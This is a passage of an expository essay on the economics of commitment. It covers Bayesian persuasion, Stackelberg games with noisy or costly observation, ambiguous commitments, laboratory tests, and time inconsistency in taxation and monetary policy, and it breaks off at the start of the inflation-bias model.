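Some authorities can commit to how they will report what they find out. Economists call the problem Bayesian persuasion when the sender binds itself to a reporting rule before learning the facts, and cheap talk when it chooses its message afterwards. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, ask when the two give the sender the same payoff. Their standard example is a prosecutor who always wants a conviction, facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. Under cheap talk, the judge always acquits because the prosecutor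 would say "guilty" in every case. A prosecutor who can commit would choose an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. A report of guilt is then right half the time, so the judge convicts whenever there is one, which is in 60 per cent of cases.

This optimal rule involves chance. Kamenica and Lin prove more generally that, with finitely many states and actions and for almost all preferences, commitment has no value if and only if some optimal reporting rule is non-random. To see why a non-random rule makes commitment unnecessary, suppose such a rule is optimal. For almost all preferences, the receiver strictly prefers the action that follows each message, so a few false messages wouldn't change that action. If the sender preferred to send a different message in some state, a rule that occasionally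 sent it there would be better, and the original rule wouldn't be optimal. The sender would therefore follow the rule without being bound to it. The theorem implies that a school that gains by committing to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students who are alike in every relevant way.

If payoffs are drawn at random, commitment has no value in at least 1/4 of cases when the receiver has two actions and at least 1/27 when there are three, and the share approaches these figures as the number of states grows. Elliot Lipnowski showed in 2020 that commitment has no value in these games if the sender's payoff varies continuously with the receiver's beliefs, and Hancart's condition also covers this result. But Kamenica and Lin point out that such continuity holds for a zero share of preferences. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent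 Motives*, find that a sender like the prosecutor, whose wishes don't depend on the facts, can make cheap talk more credible by blurring the information that favours the sender. For almost every prior belief, such a sender either gets its ideal outcome through cheap talk or would gain from commitment.

### Commitments that backfire

Suppose customs has one patrol for two roads, and a smuggler picks one of them. Customs gets 1 if the patrol is on the smuggler's road and −1 if it is not, and the smuggler gets the opposite. Game theorists call this matching pennies. Without commitment, both sides choose at random and customs averages 0. If customs commits to one road, say by building a checkpoint there, the smuggler takes the other and customs gets −1. Committing to even odds also averages 0, but no commitment does better, because the smuggler can respond to any odds by taking the road that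 is worse for customs.

With several followers, even the best mixed commitment can leave the leader worse off than not committing. Von Stengel and Zamir show this with a team of followers who all receive the same payoff, the opposite of the leader's. In a small game of this kind, customs is the leader and two smugglers each carry half of a machine. If both smugglers take the unguarded road, they succeed, and each gets 1 while customs gets −1. Otherwise everyone gets 0.

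Without commitment, the smugglers have to be unpredictable, and each must randomise separately. If they take the north road with probabilities a and b, both go north with probability ab and both go south with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Customs guards the road they are more likely to take together, so the smugglers succeed with the smaller of these two probabilities, which is never more than 1/4. Customs' expected loss is therefore at most 1/4 in any Nash equilibrium.

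Now suppose customs commits to patrol each road half the time. The smugglers no longer need to be unpredictable, because customs cannot adjust to what they do. Both can take the north road and succeed half the time, so customs now loses 1/2. Customs cannot do better by choosing other odds, because one road would then be guarded less than half the time and both smugglers could take it. The commitment lets two separate smugglers do as well as a single smuggler who controlled both halves of the machine.

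In another equilibrium, with or without commitment, customs always guards the north road and both smugglers take it, since neither smuggler gains by switching alone. But smugglers who can see the odds and talk to each other have good reason to agree on the other road.

### Binding only part of the choice

Many authorities can rule out some actions but cannot commit to a single one. Bizzotto and colleagues study a leader who commits to a set of actions and later picks one of them. They show that some menus of such sets leave the leader with less than its lowest payoff in the simultaneous game.

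Their example is a duopoly in which unit costs fall as output grows. The price is 4 minus total output, and producing q costs a firm 3q − 0.4q². Four of the leader's possible outputs matter here.

| Leader's output | Follower's best reply | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 35/48 | 0.024 |
| 1/3 | 5/9 | 0.081 |
| 5/11 (simultaneous game) | 5/11 | 0.124 |
| 1 (leadership game) | 0 | 0.400 |

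The leader can produce up to 1/8 with its old equipment, between 1/8 and 1/3 with new equipment, or more than 1/3 by outsourcing. Buying the new equipment commits the leader to the middle range. If it doesn't buy, it can choose later between the old equipment and outsourcing. The menu therefore contains two sets of quantities, those between 1/8 and 1/3 and those outside that range.

If the leader buys the equipment, it produces 1/3, the most it can. If it doesn't, there are two equilibria. In one, both firms produce 5/11. In the other, the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8, and so produces 35/48 itself. The leader would then like to produce about 0.23, but that lies in the range it has given up. Of the outputs still open to it, 1/8 is the most profitable, slightly better than anything above 1/3, so the follower's expectation is correct. A leader that fears this second equilibrium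 buys the equipment and earns 0.081, although it would have earned 0.124 without any commitment.

The harm comes from the gap in the second set. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the leader always gets at least its lowest simultaneous-game payoff if the menu is an interval partition, meaning it divides the leader's range into intervals that don't overlap. When the simultaneous game has a single equilibrium, this holds because one of the intervals contains the leader's equilibrium output, and if the leader picks that interval, the equilibrium is the only possible outcome. A menu with only "below 3/2" and "3/2 or more" even helps this leader, which picks the higher interval, produces 3/2 and earns 0.15.

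Whether commitment can hurt the leader also depends on how strongly each firm reacts to the other. In the example, a firm cuts its output by 5/6 of a unit for each extra unit it expects from its rival. In Stackelberg's market from the first section, the cut is only half a unit, and their results imply that no menu could reduce the leader's profit below the 1/9 it earns in the simultaneous game.

Overlapping intervals can do harm too. In *The Limits of Commitment*, an earlier version of the same paper, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) describe two firms that choose locations between 0 and 1 and want to be near each other. In every equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the leader's payoff is 0.5. Suppose the leader must first commit to a location in either [0, 3/4] or [1/4, 1]. If it commits to [0, 3/4], the follower may locate at 1 because it expects the leader to choose 3/4. The leader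 then chooses 3/4, and its payoff is about 0.34. The mirror image can happen if it commits to [1/4, 1], so the leader could end up with about 0.34 whichever interval it picks.

All these losses depend on the followers' expectations. If each promise led to the equilibrium the leader prefers, the leader would never do worse than in its best equilibrium without commitment. The earlier paper also finds that adding an option to a menu can't do this kind of harm as long as the old options remain. The leader can be harmed when narrower options replace a broad one, because it may then be unable to leave its choice open.

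### Committing to a set of probabilities

In those examples, the follower predicts which action the leader will pick from the set. *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games* (Collina, Derr and Roth, 2024) studies followers who have no idea which it will be. The leader commits to a set of mixtures without saying which one it will use. The followers are ambiguity-averse, so they choose whatever gives them the highest worst-case payoff over the set. The leader also judges the commitment by its own worst case, so it can't gain just by picking its favourite mixture afterwards.

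Against a single follower who can randomise, committing to a set of mixtures never beats an ordinary commitment to one mixture. The follower's cautious response to any set is an ordinary best reply to some mixture in that set. If the leader commits to that mixture alone, it can get the same response and does at least as well as in its worst case over the whole set.

Ambiguity can help when there are two followers. In the central example of *The Value of Ambiguous Commitment with Multiple Followers* (2026), a talk on the same research, an inspectorate can visit only one of two farms. A farm that plays safe gets 1. A farm that gambles gets 4 if the inspectorate visits the other farm and 0 if the inspectorate visits it. The inspectorate loses whatever the farms gain.

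A farm plays safe only if the chance of a visit is at least 3/4. The two chances add up to 1, so no announced odds can deter both farms. If neither is deterred, they gain 4 between them on average. If one is deterred, it gets 1 and the other gets at least 3. The inspectorate therefore loses at least 4 under any precise commitment. If it announces only that it will visit one of the farms, each farm has to allow for the possibility that it is certain to be visited, so both play safe and the inspectorate loses 2. Replacing the 4 with a larger number makes the advantage of the vague announcement as large as one likes.

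An inspectorate that could visit both farms and announce separate odds to each would also lose only 2. Collina and colleagues prove that in games of pure conflict like this one, a shared ambiguous commitment never beats separate precise ones. In other games it can, and they give the example of an airport with several costly checks, each of which deters one kind of offender. With separate policies, the airport must carry out every check fairly often. If it says only that it might carry out any of them on a given day, one check a day can deter everyone.

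Ambiguity can also work against a single agent who must choose one action. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) shows that an employer can gain by not saying which of several payment rules will apply. Suppose proper work costs a contractor 2 and passes either of two tests. Two shortcuts cost nothing, but each passes only one test, and the employer can afford to run only one. If the contractor knows the odds of each test, the employer has to pay 4 on average to make proper work worthwhile. If the contract doesn't say which test will count, each shortcut might earn nothing, so a payment of 2 is enough.

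But a contractor who tosses a coin between the shortcuts has an even chance of passing whichever test the employer runs, so the payment has to rise to 4 again. Dütting and colleagues prove that, in general, the employer's advantage disappears if the agent can randomise. Randomising doesn't help the farms, because a farm that gambles with some probability only lowers its worst-case payoff.

An authority also needs a way to keep its choice ambiguous. Dütting and colleagues require every payment rule in the contract to cost the employer the same once the agent does the intended work, so that the employer has no reason to favour one of them. Collina and colleagues suggest giving the choice to a third party whom everyone trusts to stay within the announced set but whose preferences nobody knows. Either way, the advantage depends on how people treat unknown odds. If the farms assumed that each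 was equally likely to get the visit, both would expect 2 from gambling, and the inspectorate would lose 4, as it does under its best precise commitment. The same could happen if the inspectorate kept the policy for years and the farms began to count the visits.

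## Commitments that agents see imperfectly or must pay to observe

A duopoly leader gains from a large output only because the follower sees it and produces less. In practice, followers often have only a press release, a trade association's estimate or a regulation they need a lawyer to interpret. In 1995 Kyle Bagwell argued that even the smallest error in what the follower observes can eliminate the leader's advantage. Other economists have disputed how far this applies outside the model, and much depends on how sure the follower is of the leader's choice before observing anything.

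### A report that is almost always right

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) uses a duopoly in which each firm has two possible outputs. The leader can produce C, its output in the simultaneous game, or a larger output, L. The follower can produce C or a smaller output, F. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays F |
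|---|---|---|
| Leader plays C | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader plays L | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

The leader does better with C than with L whatever the follower does. The follower prefers C if the leader plays C, and F if the leader plays L. In the simultaneous game, both therefore play C and get 6. If the follower sees the leader's output before choosing, the leader plays L, the follower plays F, and the leader gets 7, so committing to a single output raises the leader's payoff by 1.

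Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's output, and the report is wrong with a small probability e. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays L. If there were, the follower would know the leader's choice, attribute any report of C to error, and play F after either report. The leader would then do better by playing C, which gives it 10 instead of 7.

If the leader always plays C, the follower ignores any report of L and plays C. The leader's best output is then also C, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one in which neither player randomises. Both get 6, as they would if the follower saw nothing.

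The argument works however small e is, so Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concludes that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage. More generally, if the follower has a single best reply to each action and neither player randomises, the noisy game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the simultaneous game.

The proof also requires that every report be possible after every action. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a different flaw, in which the follower sees the leader's output perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. A follower who expects L plays F when it sees nothing, so a leader who switched to C would get 6 with probability p and 10 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 10 − 4p. If p is at least 3/4, this is no more than the 7 it gets from L, so the leader plays L and keeps its whole advantage. If p is below 2/3, the leader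 plays C. Between these values it randomises, and its expected payoff rises from 6 to 7 as p increases.

The leader can keep the advantage of commitment if the follower sees nothing one time in four and otherwise sees the leader's output directly. The leader may lose all of that advantage if the follower always gets a report that is right 99 per cent of the time, because the follower can dismiss an unexpected report as an error.

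### An equilibrium with occasional lapses

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They show that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leadership outcome when the noise is small.

In the game above, suppose the leader plays L with probability λ. The follower plays F after a report of L, and after a report of C it plays C with probability q. If the leader has played L, F is better for the follower by 1. If the leader has played C, C is better by 2. The follower is therefore willing to randomise after a report of C only if, given that report, L is twice as likely as C:

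λe = 2(1 − λ)(1 − e), so λ = (1 − e)/(1 − e/2).

The leader must be willing to randomise too. L gives it 7, except that it loses 3 when a false report of C arrives and the follower acts on it, so its average is 7 − 3eq. C gives it 10, except that it loses 4 when the follower acts on a true report, so its average is 10 − 4(1 − e)q. These are equal at

q = 3/(4 − 7e).

With an error rate of 5 per cent, the leader plays L about 97.4 per cent of the time, and the follower responds to a report of C by playing C about 82 per cent of the time. The leader's payoff is about 6.88, compared with 6 without commitment, and it approaches 7 as the error rate falls towards zero.

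Because the leader occasionally plays C, a report of C might be true, so the follower has a reason to act on it. Two in three such reports are still false, which is why the leader gets slightly less than 7.

The equilibrium exists only if e is at most 1/7. If e is larger, q would have to exceed 1; that is, L would not be worthwhile for the leader even if the follower acted on every report. (C, C) is then the only equilibrium left.

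One weakness is that the follower gains nothing from reading the reports. F is a best reply after either report, so the follower would get the same average payoff, about 2.05 at e = 0.05, by always playing F. It therefore has no incentive to choose the exact q that keeps the leader from deviating. There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays L less than 10 per cent of the time and gets about 6.15.

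Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of how players settle on one equilibrium, which selects the one near the leadership outcome. Other theories favor a different equilibrium. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Oechssler and Schlag (2000) considered a range of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all led to (C, C).

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, study games with more than two players. They find that, for all but exceptional payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise. A particular equilibrium may still disappear when noise is added, as the one with a constant L does here.

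### When looking costs something

Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, replaces the noise with a fee for observing the leader's action. The follower can pay to learn exactly what the leader did, or pay nothing and learn nothing. In an equilibrium where the leader never randomises, the follower already knows what the leader has done, so it won't pay to find out, however small the fee. The leader knows this and plays C.

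Randomising again restores the leader's advantage, this time in full. Let k be the cost of looking in the game above. Looking saves the follower 2 when the leader has played C. If the leader plays C with probability k/2, looking therefore saves the follower k on average, which makes it indifferent between looking and not looking. If the follower looks with probability 3/4 and otherwise plays F, the leader averages 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 10 = 7 from C, the same as it gets from L, so it is willing to randomise. When k is 0.1, the leader plays L 95 per cent of the time and averages 7.

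This resembles the inspection game with the roles reversed. The leader has to cheat often enough to keep the follower checking. The follower's payoff is 2 + k, which rises with the cost of looking, k, because a higher cost requires the leader to play C more often. If k is above 2/3, looking is not worthwhile whatever the leader does, and (C, C) is the only remaining equilibrium.

Leaders who choose from a continuous range of actions may be unable to use this solution. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study two rivals who spend effort to win a prize, such as lobbyists seeking a favourable law. In their model, any observation cost, however small, removes the value of commitment in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

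Their reasoning carries over to Stackelberg's market, where the leader produces x and the price is 1 minus total output. Suppose the follower looks with probability r and otherwise produces some fixed amount ŷ. The leader's expected profit is

r·x(1 − x)/2 + (1 − r)·x(1 − x − ŷ).

This curve has a single peak, so the leader has one best output and will not randomise. The follower can work out that output without looking, so it never pays the observation cost, and r is zero. Both firms then produce 1/3, and the leader loses its gain of 1/72. Morgan and Várdy note the irony that the leader loses its advantage because its profit function is well behaved. The leader would like to keep the follower uncertain, but when it chooses, it always prefers its single best output. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) extends the result to many standard games, including price competition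 between firms with different products.

Morgan and Várdy (2005) also find an exception. In what they call a tournament, the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself. A long jumper, for example, cares how far the previous jumper got, and cannot deduce the distance from how hard that jumper planned to try. Because luck also affects the result, the follower can learn something by looking even if it predicts the effort perfectly. If the cost of looking is small enough, the follower looks, and the leader keeps its whole advantage.

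### How much doubt is enough

All these results against commitment assume that the follower knows the leader's choice without observing it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think this is almost never true outside a model, because a real follower has some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Such a follower would pay something to see the leader's choice, and a leader whose choice affects what the follower sees has a reason to commit.

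To make this precise, they have to define what information is worth to the follower. In the duopoly, the follower's payoff is 6 when it doesn't see the leader's output and 2 when it does. Following an argument by Abraham Neyman, they attribute this loss to the leader's knowing that the follower will see. They therefore compare an informed follower with an uninformed one when the leader doesn't know which it is facing. If the follower sees the output with probability p, the leader randomises when p is between 2/3 and 3/4. An informed follower then averages 10/3 and an uninformed one 8/3, so information is worth 2/3. When the leader doesn't randomise, both followers get the same payoff, so information is worth nothing.

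Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that commitment also regains its value if the leader has private information about its own situation, such as its costs. Leaders with different costs choose different outputs, so the follower cannot deduce the output from the equilibrium and uses the signal. When there is little noise, every equilibrium outcome is close to the leadership outcome, except possibly over a range of costs at which all leaders choose the same output.

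Doubt about the leader's action can make information valuable to the follower, but a little doubt may not be enough. Suppose that a few leaders always play C, perhaps because they lack the capacity for L, and that all the others play L. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.1, the follower will look only if at least 5 per cent of leaders always play C. If looking does not reduce the payoff but reports are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the follower will act on a report of C only if that share exceeds about 2.6 per cent. Above that threshold, the other leaders get 6.85 from L and 6.2 from C, so they strictly prefer L and nobody has to randomise.

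Doubt of this kind doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium. If followers expect every leader to play C, they still ignore reports of L, and leaders still play C. At the same error rate, more than about 9.5 per cent of leaders would have to play L regardless for followers to take reports of L seriously in all circumstances. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer therefore show that the leader's advantage can survive, but whether it does depends on the amount and direction of the doubt.

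### What players did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game has the same structure as the one above but pays in German marks. The leadership outcome pays the leader 4.80 and the follower 2.40, and the simultaneous outcome pays the leader 3.20 and the follower 4.80. No outcome pays both players equally, which limits the role of fairness.

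Forty students played in each of three sessions, half as leaders and half as followers. They kept their roles for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy sessions, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the chip, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the opposite one on the outside, then passed the sealed envelope to a follower, who wrote down a reply before opening it. Another 22 students played ten rounds with a signal that was right 90 per cent of the time.

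| Signal correct | Rounds | Leaders choosing L in first round | Leaders choosing L in last round | Leaders choosing L overall | Leadership outcome overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% | 69% |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% | 74% |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% | 47% |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% | 61% |

When the noise was 10 per cent, most leaders chose C in the first round, which fits Bagwell's prediction fairly well, but they moved towards L with experience. With 1 per cent noise, they chose L slightly more often than with a perfect signal. Huck and Müller suspect that students with the perfect signal got bored and started trying something different.

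Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate, and leaders noticed and exploited this. After a signal of L, followers replied with C in only about 8 per cent of cases across the noisy sessions, although Bagwell's equilibrium requires that reply every time.

Huck and Müller see tentative support for van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against Bagwell's. In this game, the mixed equilibrium implies that half of all signals of C are false and that followers reply to signals of C with C between 51 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the noise. In the round-by-round counts, only 10 of the 102 signals of C were false, and followers replied with C to 88 of the 102. Followers may simply have trusted a signal that was nearly always right. In the last rounds, when play had settled, there were too few signals of C to distinguish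 this explanation from the mixed equilibrium.

The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four signal qualities and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. In a follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters* (1999), Müller examines whether followers had deferred to leaders only because they knew who had moved first. He concludes that signal quality, not knowledge of the timing, explains the results.

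In an experiment Morgan and Várdy published in 2004, leaders kept their advantage when the cost of observing their move was low and lost it when the cost was high, according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary. Perfectly rational players could produce this pattern by randomising, but so could players who make mistakes. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that the advantage returns under quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes err, because the follower then has a reason to check what the leader did.

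In *Noisy leadership* (2002), Müller, Spiegel and Güth let followers see either the leader's exact output or nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their output, as theory predicts, but they didn't exploit their position fully. Informed followers produced slightly more than their best reply, which made a large output less profitable for the leader.

The laboratory evidence suggests that a small amount of noise or a small cost rarely eliminates an advantage that is obvious to followers. Huck and Müller gave each player only two choices in their experiments, though, and suspected that a wider range might lead to outcomes between the two equilibria.

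### Publishing rules, acts and probabilities

An act is usually the easiest commitment for an authority to demonstrate. Anyone who drives past a new checkpoint can see that it exists. Agents can read a published rule just as easily, but they also need to know whether the authority follows it. If officials can quietly grant exemptions, a firm that reads the rule learns only what the authority announced.

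Bagwell's argument suggests that the danger is greatest when agents are confident of the policy but have only weak evidence about it. They will then attribute signs of a breach to error, and the authority can profit from the breach. Better evidence helps most when only a breach can produce it, as with a signed exemption that an auditor might find. Agents don't need to catch every breach. In the game above, an equilibrium in which the leader always plays L is possible if agents get hard evidence of C at least three-quarters of the times it is played.

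An authority can also make its commitment easier to observe, for example by publishing a short rule in plain language or, if it is a central bank, its minutes. It may do better to tie the commitment to something that agents check for their own reasons, as in Morgan and Várdy's tournaments. A firm that must look up the tax rate to file its return will notice if the rate has changed.

Probabilities are much harder to demonstrate. An inspector who commits to a 10 per cent chance of visiting each day gains from the commitment only if the firm knows the rate. From a single day, the firm can rule out only a rate of zero if the inspector visits, or a rate of 100 per cent if he doesn't. If the inspector stopped visiting altogether, the firm would have to go 29 days without a visit before the chance of such a gap at the promised rate fell below 5 per cent. To tell a rate of 10 per cent from one of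 5 per cent, with about a 5 per cent risk of error either way, the firm would need roughly 300 independent observations.

A firm that is sure the inspector will inspect at the promised rate will comply no matter how many visits it has counted, so the inspector can skip visits without losing the firm's compliance. This is Bagwell's argument applied to an inspection rate instead of an output.

Firms can learn the inspection probability faster by pooling their observations. A trade association with 300 member sites could collect 300 observations in a day if the inspector decided independently whether to visit each site. The authority can also make the probability easier to observe by drawing sites from a public list in front of witnesses and later publishing which ones it visited. But past visits are evidence about future ones only if the policy stays the same, and an authority could build up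 a good record and then inspect less.

The authority must also avoid revealing the result of the draw too soon. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study games of pure conflict in which the follower knows the leader's probabilities and also sees a noisy signal of the action drawn. In the matching-pennies game between customs and a smuggler, customs averages 0 when it patrols each road with equal probability. If the smuggler gets a tip about the patrol's location, and the tip is right six times in ten, he takes the other road and customs averages −0.2. The inspector and customs both want a draw that outsiders can check afterwards but cannot see before they act.

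## Why the best announced policy becomes tempting to abandon

An authority that announces the best possible policy may still want to abandon it once the agents have acted, even if they observed the policy perfectly and believed it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even if everyone agrees on the goal and the authority knows exactly how the economy works. The paper criticized the use of optimal control theory in economics. Engineers use this theory to steer machines by choosing the best action for the current situation at each moment. Unlike a rocket, a firm responds to policies it expects in the future, and may well put off investing if it expects a tax credit next year.

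### What the later decision leaves out

Suppose that in each of two periods the authority sets a policy, g₁ and then g₂, and the agents make a choice, x₁ and then x₂. Society's welfare is S(x₁, x₂, g₁, g₂). The agents look ahead, so their first choice, x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂), depends on both policies. Their second choice, x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂), depends on their first choice and both policies.

Under discretion, the authority chooses g₂ in the second period, when x₁ is already a fact. A small change in g₂ then affects welfare directly and through x₂. At the best g₂, these two effects cancel out:

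∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) = 0.

An authority that commits to g₂ at the outset has to count a third effect, because the agents will take g₂ into account when they choose x₁. Its condition is

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) + (∂X₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term multiplies the effect of expected policy on the agents' first choice by the value to society of a change in that choice. This value, shown in square brackets, includes the knock-on effect on x₂.

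The two conditions agree only if the added term is zero. This happens if the agents' first choice, x₁, does not depend on later policy, or if small changes in x₁ do not affect welfare. In all other cases, the best plan takes account of the added term, but in the second period the authority has no reason to do so because it can no longer change x₁. It would therefore prefer a different g₂ from the one it announced. Agents who foresee this will base x₁ on the policy they expect, regardless of the announcement.

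Kydland and Prescott call the discretionary policy "consistent" because each decision is the best one at the time the authority takes it. This policy is still usually worse than the best plan. The argument does not require agents to predict policy perfectly. They only need to know something about how policy responds to events, for example that governments tend to cut taxes in recessions.

### Flood plains, patents and tax credits

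In an example from Kydland and Prescott, society would be better off with no houses in a certain flood plain, but if houses are there, dams and levees are worth building. If people knew the government would never build them, nobody would live there. But people know that if enough of them build houses, the government will protect the area. So unless a law forbids building there, the houses go up and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams and levees.

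An official who compares the cost of a levee with the value of the houses behind it ignores that people built some of those houses because they expected a levee. The added term in the committed authority's condition accounts for this effect of expectations on building. A ban on building removes the problem because the number of houses then no longer depends on whether people expect a levee.

*Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) describes the same problem in disaster relief. The government warns that it won't compensate flood victims, people build anyway, and after a flood, pictures of submerged houses lead to a public outcry and a bailout. Buol and Vaughan call the bailout "time-inconsistent", which reverses the original usage. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the bailout is consistent because it is the best policy once the flood has happened, and the refusal to pay is inconsistent.

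Patents present the same temptation. Once an invention exists, society gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that decided case by case would never protect an inventor. Few people would seriously propose this policy, because it would discourage further inventions. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly prices. Kydland and Prescott wanted them to think about inflation and unemployment in the same way, by comparing rules.

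Kydland and Prescott also simulated an economy in which the government uses a tax credit for investment to reduce fluctuations. Economists estimate how firms invest, and the government picks the policy that would be best if firms kept investing that way. Firms then adjust to the new policy, the economists revise their estimates, and the government revises its policy. In one run, the first two revisions improved matters, but performance deteriorated after the third. The process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. The difference was about as large as the loss from having the economy's main variables 10 per cent away from their targets on average. In another run, the process never settled, and the fluctuations grew with every revision. Whenever it settled, they could find a simple rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. The simulations were illustrations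 with plausible numbers, and Kydland and Prescott warned that their models were far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations.

### A tax on the harvest

A tax example shows how large the loss can be. A peasant has 100 beans and can store them or plant them, and planting doubles them. The ruler can tax the harvest but not stored beans. Under a binding tax of 40 per cent, the peasant plants everything and harvests 200 beans. The ruler gets 80 and the peasant keeps 120, which is better than storing 100. Planting is worthwhile at any rate below 50 per cent, so a ruler who can commit could collect almost 100.

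After the harvest, a ruler who wants revenue has no reason to stop at 40 per cent. The 200 beans have already been grown, so he takes them all, and a peasant who foresees this plants nothing.

| | Ruler | Peasant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding tax of 40 per cent | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Peasant trusts the ruler, who takes everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Peasant foresees this and stores the beans | 0 | 100 | 100 |

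The ruler's freedom to take everything leaves him 80 beans worse off than the binding tax would, and the peasant 20 beans worse off. *Commitment, Discretion and Reputation in Noncooperative Games* (Walters, 1991) describes a game of this kind between a peasant and a dictator as a simple version of the capital-levy problem. A capital levy is a one-time tax on wealth that people already own.

According to Econlib, Colombia's government proposed a one-time tax in 2002 to pay for its fight against a rebellion. The tax was 1.2 per cent of the capital of people and businesses with assets above about $60,000. If people believe such a tax will not be repeated, it cannot discourage saving, because it falls on savings that already exist. But savers can work out that the government will be able to make the same argument the next time it needs money.

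*The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989), however, argues that a levy imposed in special circumstances need not reduce saving, even without a guarantee that it will never recur. For this to hold, people must have fully anticipated the circumstances, outsiders must be able to verify them, and the government must be unable to bring them about. Such a levy carries out a conditional rule that savers had already allowed for.

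### When the government wants what its citizens want

The ruler in the harvest example is greedy, but *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (Fischer, 1980) studies a government that has the same difficulty even though it cares only about its citizens' welfare.

Suppose a village has many peasants, each with 100 beans to store or plant and a wage worth another 300. The government needs 120 beans from each peasant for a public well, and it wants to leave them with as much as possible. It can tax the harvest or wages. A wage tax makes people work less, so for every bean it raises, they lose a second bean in earnings.

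Suppose the government promises a harvest tax of 45 per cent and the peasants plant. The tax raises 90 beans from each peasant. Raising the other 30 from wages leaves the peasant 60 beans worse off. The peasant ends up with 110 beans from the harvest and 240 from wages, or 350 in all.

Once the harvest is in, though, the government could take the whole 120 from it, a rate of 60 per cent. Nobody would work less, and each peasant would have 80 + 300 = 380 beans, so every peasant would now vote to break the promise. But a peasant who expects a rate of 60 per cent does better by storing 100 beans than by planting them and keeping 80. If only some peasants planted, the rate on their harvest would have to be even higher, so nobody plants. The government then has to raise everything from wages, at a loss of 240 beans to each peasant, who ends up with 100 + 60 = 160.

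Fischer's similar model has two periods. *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, a set of lecture notes on the model, solves the case without commitment by working backward from the second period. By then, households have already built up their capital, so the government taxes only capital, not labour. In the first period, households decide how much capital to build up given the tax they expect, which in equilibrium is the tax the government later chooses. The "benevolent dissembling government" of Fischer's title would mislead its citizens for their own good, like a village government that promised to take 45 per cent and took 60.

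According to *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies* (Tesfatsion, 1986), a government is tempted to abandon its announced policy because its constraints change as private agents act. Before planting, the village government must keep the tax low enough for peasants to want to plant. Once they have planted, that constraint is gone, although the government's goal is the same.

As Tesfatsion also notes, Fischer found no inconsistency if the government uses only taxes that don't distort choices. If the village charged each peasant a flat 120 beans regardless of harvest or wages, everyone would plant and end up with 200 + 300 − 120 = 380. The government couldn't improve on this after the harvest. Each peasant would already make the planting decision that is best for the village, so the government wouldn't need to influence it with a promise about later taxes.

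A concern for equality can also tempt a government to abandon its announced policy. In *Nonlinear Capital Taxation Without Commitment*, governments want to maximise the sum of citizens' welfare. If they could fix tax policy once and for all, the best tax on capital would be zero. Without commitment, they are most tempted to confiscate all capital and share it out.

Better foresight wouldn't remove the temptation either. Kydland and Prescott stress that a policymaker with discretion may weigh the whole future correctly. But nothing makes later policymakers consider how their decisions affect the choices people made earlier, based on the policy they expected.

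### The inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed it into what became the standard model. Firms and workers settle wages for the coming year on the basis of the inflation they expect, π_e. The central bank then chooses actual inflation, π. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour turns out cheaper for firms than planned, so they hire more and unemployment falls:

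u = u_n − c(π − π_e).

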